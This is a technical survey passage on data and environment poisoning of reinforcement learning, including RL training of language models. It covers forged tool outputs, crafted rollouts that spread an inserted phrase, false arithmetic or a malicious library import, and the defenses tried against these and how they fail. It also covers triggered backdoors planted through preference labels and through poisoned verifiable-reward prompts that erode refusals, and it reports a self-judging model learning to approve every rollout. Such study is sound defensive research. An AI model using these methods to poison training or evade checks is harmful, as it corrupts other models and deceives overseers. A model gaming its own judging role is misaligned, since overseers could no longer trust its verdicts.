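An attacker who can't change rewards may still be able to change the results of actions. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods. It assumes that the attacker knows the true environment, that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, and that every policy keeps returning to every state.

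Under these assumptions, changing rewards always works. For each state $s$ and alternative action $a$, let $\chi(s,a)$ be the change in average reward if the target policy switched to $a$ in that state, plus the required lead, divided by how often the altered policy visits $s$. Negative values count as zero. The smallest possible value for the largest reward change then satisfies

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\max\chi \;\le\; \max|\hat R - R| \;\le\; \max\chi$$

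where $\kappa$ measures how much actions overlap in where they lead, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical results. For A and B, the limits are 0.15 and 0.3.

An attack that changes where actions lead can fail, for example when every state gives the same reward and the agent has no reason to prefer one destination over another. In a four-state test, this attack became impossible when the target policy had to beat other policies by more than 0.85, while changing rewards always worked. In a later paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Rakhsha and colleagues concluded that an attacker who can change both rewards and where actions lead can easily succeed under mild conditions. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes more recent attacks that covertly steer an agent between states or target several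 agents learning together.

The first paper also covers agents that learn during the attack. It assumes that the agent's *regret*, the reward it has lost by not following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than the number of steps. The agent then deviates from the target policy in a shrinking share of steps. The average size of the attacker's changes also shrinks if the attacker leaves the target actions alone, as when lowering the reward for A instead of raising the reward for B.

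Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, studied a weaker attacker that can only replace the agent's chosen action with another before it takes effect. The agent receives a true reward but credits it to the wrong action.

With only A and B available, this attacker could carry out B whenever the agent chooses A, and A whenever it chooses B. B would then appear to be worth 1.0 and A 0.8, so the agent would learn to choose B. But the attacker would have to intervene at every step, and the agent would still collect A's full reward. Adding an action C, worth 0.3, makes a cheaper attack possible. The attacker carries out C whenever the agent chooses A, and leaves B alone. A then appears to be worth 0.3, and the agent learns to choose B. This cheaper attack requires the target action to be better than the worst available action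 in every state. If $g$ is the smallest such gap and $\mathcal{R}(T)$ bounds the agent's regret after $T$ steps, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{substitutions}] \le \frac{\mathcal{R}(T)}{g}$$

Here $g = 0.5$, so an agent with a regret of at most 50 can be misled with at most 100 substitutions on average.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment must first find out which actions are worst. Liu and Lai proved that, against one standard algorithm, the number of substitutions this attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Simulations with ten states and five actions agreed with this result. The proofs apply only to problems with finite numbers of states and actions.

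### Problems that resist poisoning

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which problems an attacker can poison with little tampering when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. An attack meets this standard if the total tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes and the agent follows the target policy in all but a shrinking share of them.

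Shared features can rule out attacks that need only a little tampering. Suppose the features of action M are exactly halfway between those of A and B. An agent that fits a linear model always estimates M's reward as the average of its estimates for A and B. An average can't exceed both values, so no false rewards can make M look better than both A and B.

The test for the general case solves an optimization problem to find false rewards that give the target actions the largest possible lead $\varepsilon^*$ in every state the target policy visits. These rewards must be linear in the features and limited in size, and must leave the target actions' own rewards unchanged. If $\varepsilon^* > 0$, an attack can succeed with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, the tampering needed grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a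 learning algorithm with no special defenses.

The team tested this on three simulated control tasks. The tasks are not linear, so the team trained a neural network to find features that made them approximately linear. Repeated training runs gave different features, and the same task could be predicted vulnerable with one set and resistant with another. For each task, the team collected 100 versions predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be resistant, and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

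| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attack cost leveled off | Predicted vulnerable: agent learned the target | Predicted resistant: attack failed, judged by cost | Predicted resistant: attack failed, judged by behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, but they describe the learned features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say the guarantee may not hold for the original task. Relying on this kind of resistance would be even harder in a language model, whose internal features change as it trains.

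### One false environment among several learners

Most of these attackers can tamper with everything the agent learns from, but a worker usually supplies only part of it. Suppose a learner averages the rewards for A and B over all workers, and an attacker supplies a quarter of the reports on each. If the other workers report A ahead by 0.2 on average, the attacker has to report B ahead by 1.0 to put it ahead by 0.1 overall, because $0.75 \times (-0.2) + 0.25 \times 1.0 = 0.1$. If rewards are 0 or 1, this means reporting every B as a success and every A as a failure. With less than a sixth of the reports, even that wouldn't raise B's average to A's.

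Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, tested an attacker who controls a limited share of the system. In *federated* reinforcement learning, each participant trains its own copy of the policy and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them. The attacker trains its copy on false observations of its own environment. It could do this by buying a participating device and feeding false signals to the device's sensors.

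The experiments ran for 200 rounds of 50 local training steps each, with one attacker among three or four participants. The attacker shifted its rewards in the direction that would most reduce the policy's performance, with a total shift of 1. It kept two critics, the networks that predict future reward. It used the critic trained on the true rewards to help choose the shift, and sent the server the one trained on the false rewards.

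The attack lowered the shared policy's reward in most of the simulated control tasks, and worked better against PPO than against a simpler policy gradient method. Random reward changes had little effect on PPO. The team also proved that a small enough shift by one participant lowers overall performance under certain conditions, though the proof covers a smaller range of shifts as the number of participants grows. An attacker who controls a quarter to a third of the system is strong, so these results provide little evidence about a network with hundreds of workers.

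*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves such attacks out of its analysis because manipulating environments or rewards is "often impractical". That assumption is reasonable when participants can't control the environment they learn from, but poor for rollout workers, whose own machines may run the environment.

Timing may also matter. The attackers in *When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) alter the weight updates directly. In one test, they did more damage by targeting only the 5.7% of states where the policy was least certain than by targeting every state.

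### Rewards that a trainer can recompute

A trainer can easily deal with forged rewards when a language model is solving math problems. The trainer has the submitted text and the answer key, so it can ignore the reported score and compute its own.

About 9% of INTELLECT-2's problems were coding tasks. Workers reported the unit-test results for these themselves, and the bounds check would not have caught a false pass. A worker could have reported that four of eight failed programs had passed, giving those four advantages of +1 and the others −1. The worker could then have reinforced whatever the four had in common without solving any problems.

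In that design, however, the model had finished writing before the tests ran, so a forged result could affect the reward but not the text. A trainer could correct the result by rerunning the tests on the submitted program. This takes extra computing power and a secure place to run untrusted code, but it doesn't require generating the response again, which takes the most computation.

Some rewards come from human judgment, and no program can recompute them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied training on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one and an attacker has swapped some of the labels, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. For a simplified class of policies with fixed features, they showed that swapping a label changes that pair's gradient by the same amount regardless of the current weights. A defender can therefore calculate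 in advance which swaps would do the most damage and drop those pairs, without knowing which labels are false. The defender needs an upper limit on the number of swaps, and loses some honest data even if nobody attacks.

### Forged tool outputs

Recomputing the reward is not enough when a model uses tools as it works. A coding agent may run a program, read the error message and try again. A research agent may search the web and base its answer on the pages it finds. If these tools run on the worker's machine, the worker can change what the model sees during a rollout. Rakhsha and colleagues made a similar point in 2020. They wrote that manipulating transitions is more natural than manipulating rewards for conversational agents, because the agent's state is the conversation so far.

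Write such a rollout as $a_1, x_1, a_2, x_2, \dots$, where $a_t$ is text from the model and $x_t$ is the tool output that follows. Let $h_t$ be everything before $a_t$. The probability of the rollout is

$$\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(x_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $E$ describes how the tools respond. The model's weights don't affect $E$, so it disappears when the trainer takes the gradient of the logarithm:

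$$\nabla_\theta \log P = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The trainer can therefore compute the update without knowing how real tools would have responded. If a worker replaces $E$ with a false version $\hat E$, the update improves the policy's performance in $\hat E$. Checks on token probabilities should still accept the model's text, because the right model generated it from the context it was given. The final reward can also be correct.

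Suppose an agent can use either of two search tools, and four of a group's eight rollouts use each. The worker makes the first tool return useless pages, so all four rollouts that rely on it fail. Two of the four that use the second tool succeed. The successful rollouts get an advantage of 1.73 and the failed ones −0.58, so rollouts using the second tool average +0.58 and those using the first average −0.58. The trainer's recomputed rewards match the worker's reports, and the policy learns to avoid a tool that works well elsewhere.

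A worker could use the same method to reinforce an unrelated habit by returning helpful tool output when the habit is present and useless output when it is absent. The habit must appear before the model calls the tool. In the earlier example of a trait in half of all answers, a worker that could only withhold rollouts needed about 20 draws to fill a group of eight. If the tool output fully determined success, the first eight draws would be enough more than 99% of the time, because the group would need only one rollout with the trait and one without.

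This power depends on how much the model relies on its tools. If it can solve a problem without them, false output may not change the result. Rakhsha and colleagues found the same limit for altered transitions, which can't affect learning if every next state gives the same reward. A false search result also can't make a wrong answer match the answer key, though it could contain the right answer, which workers often know.

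The worker can run a different command from the one the model wrote and return the real result, as in Liu and Lai's attack, rather than invent output. The table compares these options.

| What the worker falsifies | Example | Does recomputing the reward fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reporting a pass for a program that failed | Yes, if the trainer reruns the tests |
| Tool output | Showing the model an invented error message or web page | No |
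| Action | Running a different command and returning its real output | No |

No published experiment appears to have tested forged tool outputs from an outside worker in decentralized language-model training. The attack follows from the policy gradient formula, but how quickly a model would learn from the forged outputs is unknown.

To detect such a forgery, someone has to repeat the tool calls or run the tools on a machine the worker doesn't control. Repeating them works well for programs that always give the same output, but less well for live web pages, which can change between the rollout and the check, or for commands that sometimes time out. A trainer could avoid some of these differences by giving every worker the same saved copy of the web pages and checking the model's searches against it.

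## Crafted rollouts that still earn full reward

A worker that writes its own rollouts can take a correct solution, add a sentence that the policy would never write, and still earn the full reward, because the usual reward rule checks little more than the final answer. The trainer then reinforces the added sentence along with the solution. Blagoev and colleagues did this with an irrelevant phrase, a false sum and an unwanted software library, and all three spread to honest workers' models.

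### One advantage for the whole answer

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end. The advantages therefore separate good answers from bad ones within a group, but don't show which parts of an answer made it good.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the update from one group simplifies to

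$$g = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar\psi_{\text{correct}} - \bar\psi_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the fraction of correct answers. $\bar\psi_{\text{correct}}$ is the average weight change that would make the correct answers more likely, and $\bar\psi_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same for the wrong ones. Anything common to both kinds of answer tends to cancel out. A phrase that appears in every correct answer and in no wrong one doesn't cancel, and the formula treats it exactly like the reasoning that led to the answer.

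The problem is in the training objective, so more training data would not help. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the objective is the probability that the checking program accepts a response, averaged over prompts. A flawed response that the program accepts therefore counts as much as a good one.

The attacker can also partly control how much each token counts. The version of GRPO that Blagoev and colleagues used divides a rollout's update by its length, so a phrase gets twice as much weight per token in a 60-token solution as in a 120-token one.

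### Why a phrase the policy never uses can spread

Ordinary training rarely reinforces a very unlikely token, because the policy has to generate the token first. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes this as a weakness of policy gradient methods, since good but improbable steps get little reinforcement. The same limitation also protects the policy from learning odd behaviors.

Honest sampling limits how much training reinforces unlikely tokens, because it rarely produces them. A crafted rollout removes this protection. When a rollout contains a token of probability $\pi$, the update raises the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to $\hat{A}(1-\pi)$, so the push is strongest for the least likely tokens. If $\pi$ is one in a million, honest sampling produces the token so rarely that the average push is about $10^{-6}\hat{A}$. An attacker who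 writes the token into a quarter of the rollouts raises the average to $0.25\hat{A}$, 250,000 times as much.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, using a GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model and no attacker. Tokens with a probability below 0.25 produced much larger gradients than likely tokens. Updating only these unlikely tokens changed the probabilities in nearly the same way as updating all tokens, and it changed the likely tokens' probabilities more than updating those tokens directly did. Their simplest remedy multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha\pi + (1-\alpha)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this would halve the push on a new phrase, which might slow an attack but wouldn't stop it. They designed the remedy to improve training, and nobody seems to have tested it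 against crafted text.

Importance ratios could in principle correct for crafted rollouts, but the trainer would need the attacker's actual token probabilities, which it doesn't have. If an attacker always writes a certain token at a certain point, the behavior policy's probability for it is 1. If the current policy gives that token a probability of one in a million, the correct ratio is also one in a million, and the token has almost no effect. Blagoev and colleagues' honest models made one update per batch and treated every rollout as their own, so all the ratios were 1. A trainer that recomputes the denominator from a stored policy also gets the wrong ratio, because it divides by the probability that an honest worker would have given the token.

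### The inserted phrase

The experiments used four nodes, one of them malicious. The nodes exchanged only text, and each updated its own copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the rollouts from all four. Blagoev and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random seeds and measured the attack success rate on the honest models' answers to held-out questions. They published the work in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026, along with code for the attacks and defenses.

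In the phrase attack, the malicious node submitted correct solutions to grade-school math problems but began each solution with "All hail to the thief". Within 20 iterations, nearly all of the honest models' answers contained the phrase. The models still solved problems in the usual format. In one sample answer, an honest model wrote the phrase, added up the cost of some laptops and phones, and gave the right change.

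Blagoev and colleagues noticed that in about the first 15 iterations, honest models often wrote something a word or two away from the phrase, which suggests they learned it piece by piece. The wording doesn't have to make sense, either. In another run, the team started every sentence with the nonsense words "Gleeb Glorp Glub", and honest models learned to do the same.

The starting model probably made this easier. It was a base model without instruction tuning, and its first attempts were mostly gibberish. The attacker's rollouts were among the few that earned full reward, so the honest models learned the task and the phrase together. An honest model that had begun to copy these rollouts would have been more likely to get the format right in answers that also used the phrase, and its rollouts would then have helped spread the phrase to the others. A network that starts from a strong reasoning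 model doesn't go through this early phase of mostly failed attempts.

It is unclear how long the phrase would last if the attacker left. Once it appears equally often in correct and wrong answers, ordinary training does not discourage it, so the policy would probably keep using it until some part of the reward penalized it.

### False arithmetic

The second attack taught models that two plus two makes five. The attacker searched the math dataset for solutions containing 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 and changed the result of that step to 5. The later steps still used 4, so the final answer was still right. In one altered solution, milk costs 2 × $2 = $5, but the shopping total on the next line uses $4.

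This attack used vertical generation, so the attacker could choose its prompts and fill whole groups. Half of each group contained the false sum, and the other half was random text that earned no reward. This split has the strongest effect. The questions came unchanged from the dataset, so they would pass a check for genuine prompts.

After 20 iterations, more than half of the answers that needed to add or multiply 2 and 2 contained the false result, and the rate eventually reached about 90%. The honest models' rewards stayed close to those of a run without an attacker, so someone watching the training curve would have had little warning.

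Part of the remaining 10% comes from how the team counted successes. Honest models sometimes learned to give answers other than 4 without settling on 5. One response included 2 × 2 = 6 and, a little later, 2 + 2 = 3, and the team counted both as failures of the attack. Such errors might satisfy an attacker who only wanted bad arithmetic, and the team also plots a looser success rate that includes them.

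The reward probably also works against the 2 × 2 = 5 error to some extent. The attacker's solutions made the error and then ignored it. Some of the honest models' answers also carried on from 4, but others used the 5 in the next step and ended with a wrong answer, which earned nothing. In groups from honest nodes, the error would therefore tend to go with lower rewards, and training would discourage it there. The inserted phrase doesn't lower the reward, so training doesn't discourage it in this way.

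The team didn't try the arithmetic attack in horizontal generation, because everyone there answers the same prompts and few of those prompts involve 2 and 2. An attacker would face the same difficulty in a vertical network that assigns prompts, which is another reason to use seeded assignment, as INTELLECT-2 did.

### An unwanted library

In the library attack, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a model trained for programming, answered math questions by writing short Python programs. A program earned a reward of 1 if it printed the right answer. In horizontal generation, the attacker submitted working programs that imported an extra library and used it for simple operations such as multiplication. One poisoned honest model imported a multiplication function to calculate 50 × 3.

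The function returned the right result, but whoever owns such a library could also make it do other things, perhaps in a later update. This attack is the most worrying of the three in practice, since coding agents run much of the code they write. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, describes the same weakness in GRPO, which reinforces the code in a trajectory whenever the final answer is correct, whether or not running that code contributed to it.

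The success rate reached just over 50%. This test was stricter than the one for the phrase, because it counted an attack as successful only if the hidden line inside the library function ran. A program that imported the library without calling the function, or that crashed before reaching that line, didn't count. Some problems may also have no natural use for the library's functions.

The strength of the starting model may also have mattered. A programming model already strongly tends to write multiplication with an asterisk, and correct programs from honest nodes keep reinforcing that tendency and weaken the attacker's influence.

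The attack also requires the imported library to be installed on the machine where the trainer runs the programs. In a sandbox with only approved packages, the program would crash and earn no reward, and the trainer would penalize the import. An attacker could get around this by misusing an approved package, but would first need some control over that package.

### How much the attacker has to supply

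Blagoev and colleagues varied the number of poisoned rollouts in the horizontal phrase attack. With 3 or 6 of the 12 rollouts in each group poisoned, the attack succeeded every time in under 20 iterations. With only 1 of 12 (8%) poisoned, it had very little success.

The advantage formula alone wouldn't predict such a sharp difference. If every honest answer failed, one poisoned rollout in twelve would have a pull of 0.28, and three would have 0.43. But the honest models were also learning to solve the problems, which reduces the pull. At 50% honest accuracy, one poisoned rollout has a pull of 0.08 and three have 0.19. A weak attack may therefore not take hold before the honest models become accurate enough to overwhelm it. That would also fit the slower progress of most attacks against 3-billion-parameter models.

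The vertical attack remained more effective at low malicious shares, but it used false arithmetic instead of the phrase, so the two attacks can't be compared directly. Still, the 8% result is little reassurance for a network in which each worker fills its own groups.

A 25% share is also large for a network with hundreds of workers. One person could reach it by running many nodes, but the experiments don't show the effect of a single dishonest worker among hundreds.

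### Attackers without the answer key

The attacks above assume that the attacker knows the right answers. In the length attack, guessing the answers by majority vote worked about as well as using the answer key. This should also work for crafted text, because wrong guesses do the attacker little harm.

In vertical generation, every rollout in a group built around a wrong answer earns zero. Because the rewards are all equal, the group has no effect on the model. The attacker wastes some effort but doesn't teach the model to avoid the phrase.

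In horizontal generation, a wrong guess can push the policy away from the phrase. Suppose 3 of a group's 12 rollouts are poisoned and 3 of the 9 honest ones are correct. The combined pull on the phrase is +0.25 if the poisoned rollouts are also correct and −0.14 if they are wrong. However, the majority is most likely to be wrong on problems that the honest nodes can't solve either. If none of the nine honest rollouts is correct, the wrong guess again has no effect.

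### A penalty for drifting from the original model

An obvious defense is to hold the policy close to the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. Blagoev and colleagues left this penalty out of their main experiments because recent work had found that it used memory without improving training. When they repeated the horizontal phrase attack with $\beta$ at 0.01 and 0.1, neither setting gave much protection, and the penalty slowed honest learning.

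The size of the penalty helps explain why. In the textbook form of this objective, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(o \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)\, e^{\,r(o)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that earns 1 becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to one that earns 0. With $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is $e^{100}$. GRPO rescales its rewards, so these exact figures don't apply to it, but penalties of this size clearly allow large changes. They have to, because learning the task also requires a large change. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from learning the phrase would probably stop it from learning most of the task as well.

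### Checking token likelihoods

The token-likelihood check that failed to detect the length attack rejects a rollout if any token falls outside the most likely candidates at its position. It takes a single pass, which requires much less compute than generating the text again, but it works only if all nodes have the same model.

In the November 2025 version of the paper, the check caught 100% of the rollouts with the inserted phrase, averaged over 20 iterations. The check rejects a rollout if even one token is surprising enough, and the phrase has several such tokens. It also stopped the library attack, presumably for the same reason. But it caught only 21.5% of the rollouts with false arithmetic. After "2 + 2 =", a small model gives most of its probability to 4, but 5 is still one of its more likely choices, and the rest of the solution is ordinary mathematics.

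| Attack | Token-likelihood check | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | 100% caught | 91.7% caught |
| False arithmetic | 21.5% caught | 95.2% caught |
| Unwanted library | Stopped | Not used successfully |

The defense's perfect score against the phrase depends on the attacker wanting particular words. With 50 permitted tokens at each position, there are more than 300 million possible five-token continuations of a text, and all of them would pass. An attacker who wanted to spread an opinion or a style could search these for suitable wording. Blagoev and colleagues suggest making generation exactly reproducible, which would close this gap for networks that can do it.

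A network would also need to run the check from the beginning, because if honest models have already learned the phrase, their copies assign it a high probability, and a check based on those copies will accept it.

### A separate judge

When nodes train different models, an unlikely token may just mean that another model wrote the text. For this case, Blagoev and colleagues used the judge model, which also failed to stop the length attack. It writes a criticism of each rollout and then says yes or no. The rollout's reward becomes

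$$r = r_{\text{verifiable}} \times r_{\text{judge}}$$

where $r_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

The first version of the paper used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the judge, which caught 91.7% of the phrase rollouts and 95.2% of the false arithmetic. The team had to tune how the judge's tokens were sampled. Always taking the most likely next token worked very poorly, while sampling from too many candidates let too many attacks through by chance, so they used the top ten. Blagoev and colleagues also report that they couldn't get the judge to work on code, which is hard to assess by reading. Only the likelihood check is left to catch the library attack, and a network that mixes different models can't use that check.

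The judge has to answer yes or no because GRPO compares answers with one another. Early in training, most honest answers are gibberish. If the judge scored answers out of 10, a poisoned solution might get a 6 and the gibberish a 1, so the poisoned solution would still get a large positive advantage.

A judge that lets through one phrase rollout in twelve may still give the phrase little reinforcement. GRPO gives rare successes a lot of weight, but a rejected rollout stays in the group with a reward of zero, so the trainer may penalize the phrase in it. In a horizontal group of 12 with 3 poisoned rollouts, if the judge's mistakes are independent and all nine honest answers fail, the judge reduces the average pull toward the phrase from 0.43 to about 0.05. If just one honest answer earns a reward, the average becomes −0.03, and training starts to discourage the phrase.

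A vertical attacker avoids this penalty. If the judge rejects every rollout in the attacker's group, all the rewards are zero and the group has no effect on the policy, but if one poisoned rollout passes, training reinforces it. At the measured rate for false arithmetic, the average pull in the attacker's groups falls from 0.5 to about 0.04 but never turns negative. The attacker could also run the same judge locally and submit only the rollouts that pass.

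The judge slowed honest training somewhat, presumably because it rejected good answers too. It must also already understand the task. Such a judge is easy to find for grade-school math, but a network training a state-of-the-art model may not have a better model to use as the judge. Attackers can also include text designed to make the judge approve a bad answer, a known problem for language-model judges that Blagoev and colleagues mention but leave for later work.

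### When the model judges its own training data

Blagoev and colleagues tried using the model in training as the judge, which would avoid the need for a stronger model and let the judge improve as the model did. The model's best strategy turned out to be accepting everything.

Suppose a model is rewarded according to $r_{\text{verifiable}} \times r_{\text{judge}}$ and also learns to give the verdict. Saying yes to a correct answer earns 1, saying no to it earns 0, and either verdict on a wrong answer earns 0. Saying no therefore never earns a reward, even when the answer contains the attacker's phrase, because the training signal doesn't identify malicious rollouts. The model can maximize its reward by saying yes every time.

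To change this, the trainer would need to reward the model for rejecting rollouts that the trainer knew were bad. It could plant such rollouts itself, but then the model would learn to reject the kinds of manipulation the trainer had thought of.

The team also asked the trained models to criticize and rewrite incoming rollouts, but the results were too unstable to use. Sometimes a model removed the malicious part, and sometimes it copied the rollout unchanged and so learned the attacker's text from its own rewrite.

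### Giving each part of an answer its own credit

The more basic remedy is to reward each token separately instead of giving the whole answer one score. Blagoev and colleagues call this an ideal defense, since it would let a model learn from a nearly perfect solution without learning the phrase inserted in it. They consider it impractical because it would require a model that already knew the task well enough to assess every token.

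A trainer may be able to handle some attacks with fewer resources by estimating each step's advantage, which in reinforcement learning theory is the change the step makes to the expected reward. If the policy solves a problem half the time from the beginning, and still half the time when its answer starts with the inserted phrase, the phrase's own advantage is zero, whatever happens later in the answer. If writing 2 + 2 = 5 lowers the policy's chance of success from 50% to 20%, that step has an advantage of −0.3. The trainer could estimate these values without a judge by letting the policy continue from several points in a submitted answer and scoring the results.

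*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews several methods of this kind. One divides an answer into segments and gives each its own advantage, and another breaks a reference solution into subproblems that a program can check. These methods aim to improve learning, and no one appears to have tested them against crafted rollouts. Sampling extra continuations would also add to the work that the trainer wanted to distribute. Using a harmless-looking library that works correctly would get an advantage of about zero, so training would not discourage the habit in a model that had already learned it.

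### Follow-up work

No independent replication seems to have appeared by the end of 2026. The closest follow-up, *F-TIS* (Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues, 2026), is by some of the same researchers and doesn't involve an attacker. In it, two different models train on each other's rollouts. The method drops a rollout from the update if it has a negative advantage and is very unlikely under the receiving model. It keeps every rollout with a positive advantage, however unlikely, on the grounds that a good answer from another model still points in a useful direction.

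The policy makes sense among honest partners. A 3-billion-parameter programming model that trained with a smaller one scored 59% on a set of harder math problems, compared with 47.8% when it trained alone, although an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model fell from 57.5% to 54%. But the filter never removes a crafted rollout that earns full reward, and it even helps the attacker a little. If half of a group is worthless text, the trainer uses that half to calculate the advantages but leaves it out of the update, so the poisoned half keeps its large advantages and the model doesn't train on the gibberish. A strict likelihood check would block this attack, but it would also block the unfamiliar answers that made the collaboration worthwhile.

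All of the attack experiments used models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters on grade-school math or short programs. Larger models may resist the attacks because they solve more problems without the attacker's help, or they may learn an inserted habit from fewer examples. The published results don't settle which effect is stronger. The defenses were tested only against attackers who didn't take them into account when writing rollouts. Blagoev and colleagues plan to try rollouts that contain no malicious text but carry a hidden preference in ordinary answers. Neither the likelihood check nor the judge is designed to detect such a preference.

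## Planting triggered backdoors through reinforcement learning data

The honest models that learned "All hail to the thief" wrote it in nearly every answer, so anyone who read a few answers would have noticed. An attacker can avoid this by tying the behavior to a trigger, a feature of the input that the attacker can supply later. The result is a backdoor only if the behavior appears when the trigger is present and the model otherwise performs as it would have without the attack.

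The second requirement keeps a backdoor hidden because trainers judge a model by averages. If a fraction $q$ of prompts contain the trigger and the trigger lowers the score on those prompts by $d$, the average falls by $qd$. With a trigger in one prompt in 10,000, the average falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a benchmark of 500 problems has about a 5% chance of containing the trigger. The prompts that teach the backdoor also contain the trigger, but they won't lower the reward curve if the answers to them still earn full reward.

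*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows that a backdoor can have almost no measured effect when its trigger is absent. The poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on an ordinary test of command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to other prompts without the trigger. Their capability scores matched those of an unpoisoned model.

To show that a backdoor works, an experimenter has to compare the poisoned model with a clean one, both with and without the trigger. The clean model has to be tested with the trigger because some triggers are instructions that could change the behavior of even an unpoisoned model.

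### Poisoned preference labels

Before verifiable rewards became common, most reinforcement learning on language models used human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and its scores became the policy's rewards. A dishonest annotator could therefore change what the policy learned without modifying the policy directly.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs from 73% to about 43%, so it preferred the harmful answer more than half the time. Poisoning 5% cut it to 28%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 74%.

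Getting the backdoor from the reward model into the policy was harder. It took about 5% poisoned data, or 3% if the trainer made two passes or the attacker targeted a single topic. Rando and Tramèr say this is partly because the annotator doesn't control the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. Their attack also depended on the trainer reusing the annotators' prompts at that stage, so that the policy trained on prompts containing the secret word. By contrast, a rollout worker supplies the answers but may have no control over the prompts.

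Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, considered an annotator who can only swap labels on existing data. The trigger was a question beginning with "How", and the target behavior was a longer answer. The poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's for 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% of those without it. The trigger raised the rate by only about 16 percentage points, but the attacker didn't have to insert anything into the prompts.

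Both attacks need a reward that depends on human labels. GRPO with a verifiable reward uses no such labels, so *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction".

### Poisoned prompts under a verifiable reward

Two months before that paper, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor in models trained with GRPO and a verifiable reward. Their attacker adds prompts with correct answers to the training set but does not change the reward rule. Each added prompt attaches a harmful request to an ordinary problem, under a long set of instructions that serves as the trigger.

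The rule checks only the answer to the problem attached to the harmful request. A response that refuses the request stops without solving the problem and earns nothing, while one that complies and also solves the problem earns full reward. Training therefore penalizes refusal, even though no rule covers it.

A lone compliant, correct response in a group of refusals gets a large advantage, but a group of only refusals provides no training signal. The attack therefore needs prompts that the model sometimes complies with. Guo and colleagues tested candidate prompts on other open models and kept those with the most varied results. Without this selection, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 64.5% to 47.8%. The attack's training amplifies compliance that safety training had made rare but had not removed.

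The team added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of 8,000 math problems, 13,000 science problems and 10,000 coding problems, or about 2% of the data. They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the math results for two of them.

| Model and training data | Attack success with trigger | Safety score without trigger | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 13.9% | 35.0% | 61.1% |
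| Qwen2.5-7B, clean data | 15.6% | 33.5% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, clean and poisoned data | 67.1% | 33.2% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 9.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, clean data | 10.7% | 22.6% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, clean and poisoned data | 75.7% | 22.1% | 38.1% |

A higher safety score is better. Llama's fell by more than five points, but it fell almost as far with clean data, so the poisoned prompts were not the main cause. The reward and entropy curves also looked normal. Across all five models and three kinds of task, the success rate with the trigger averaged 69%, compared with 14% for the original models. (The abstract gives the average loss of safety as 73%, but the rise in the results table averages 55 percentage points.)

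These rates count the attack as successful if any of eight sampled answers is harmful, while the other two columns average over samples. An attacker with only one try would succeed less often. In a separate analysis of how often the Qwen model gave harmful answers, its mean score rose from 0.05 to 0.35.

Even before poisoning, the trigger raised the Qwen model's success rate from 2% to 18% on one benchmark, from 23% to 31% on another and from 17% to 21% on a third. After poisoning, the rates with the trigger were 59%, 64.5% and 72%, so most of the effect came from training.

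The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the training set, and 200 worked about as well in large sets as in small ones. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt with each other, which probably helps explain this. An ordinary math problem contains no harmful request to refuse, so adding more of them does little to counteract the poisoned prompts.

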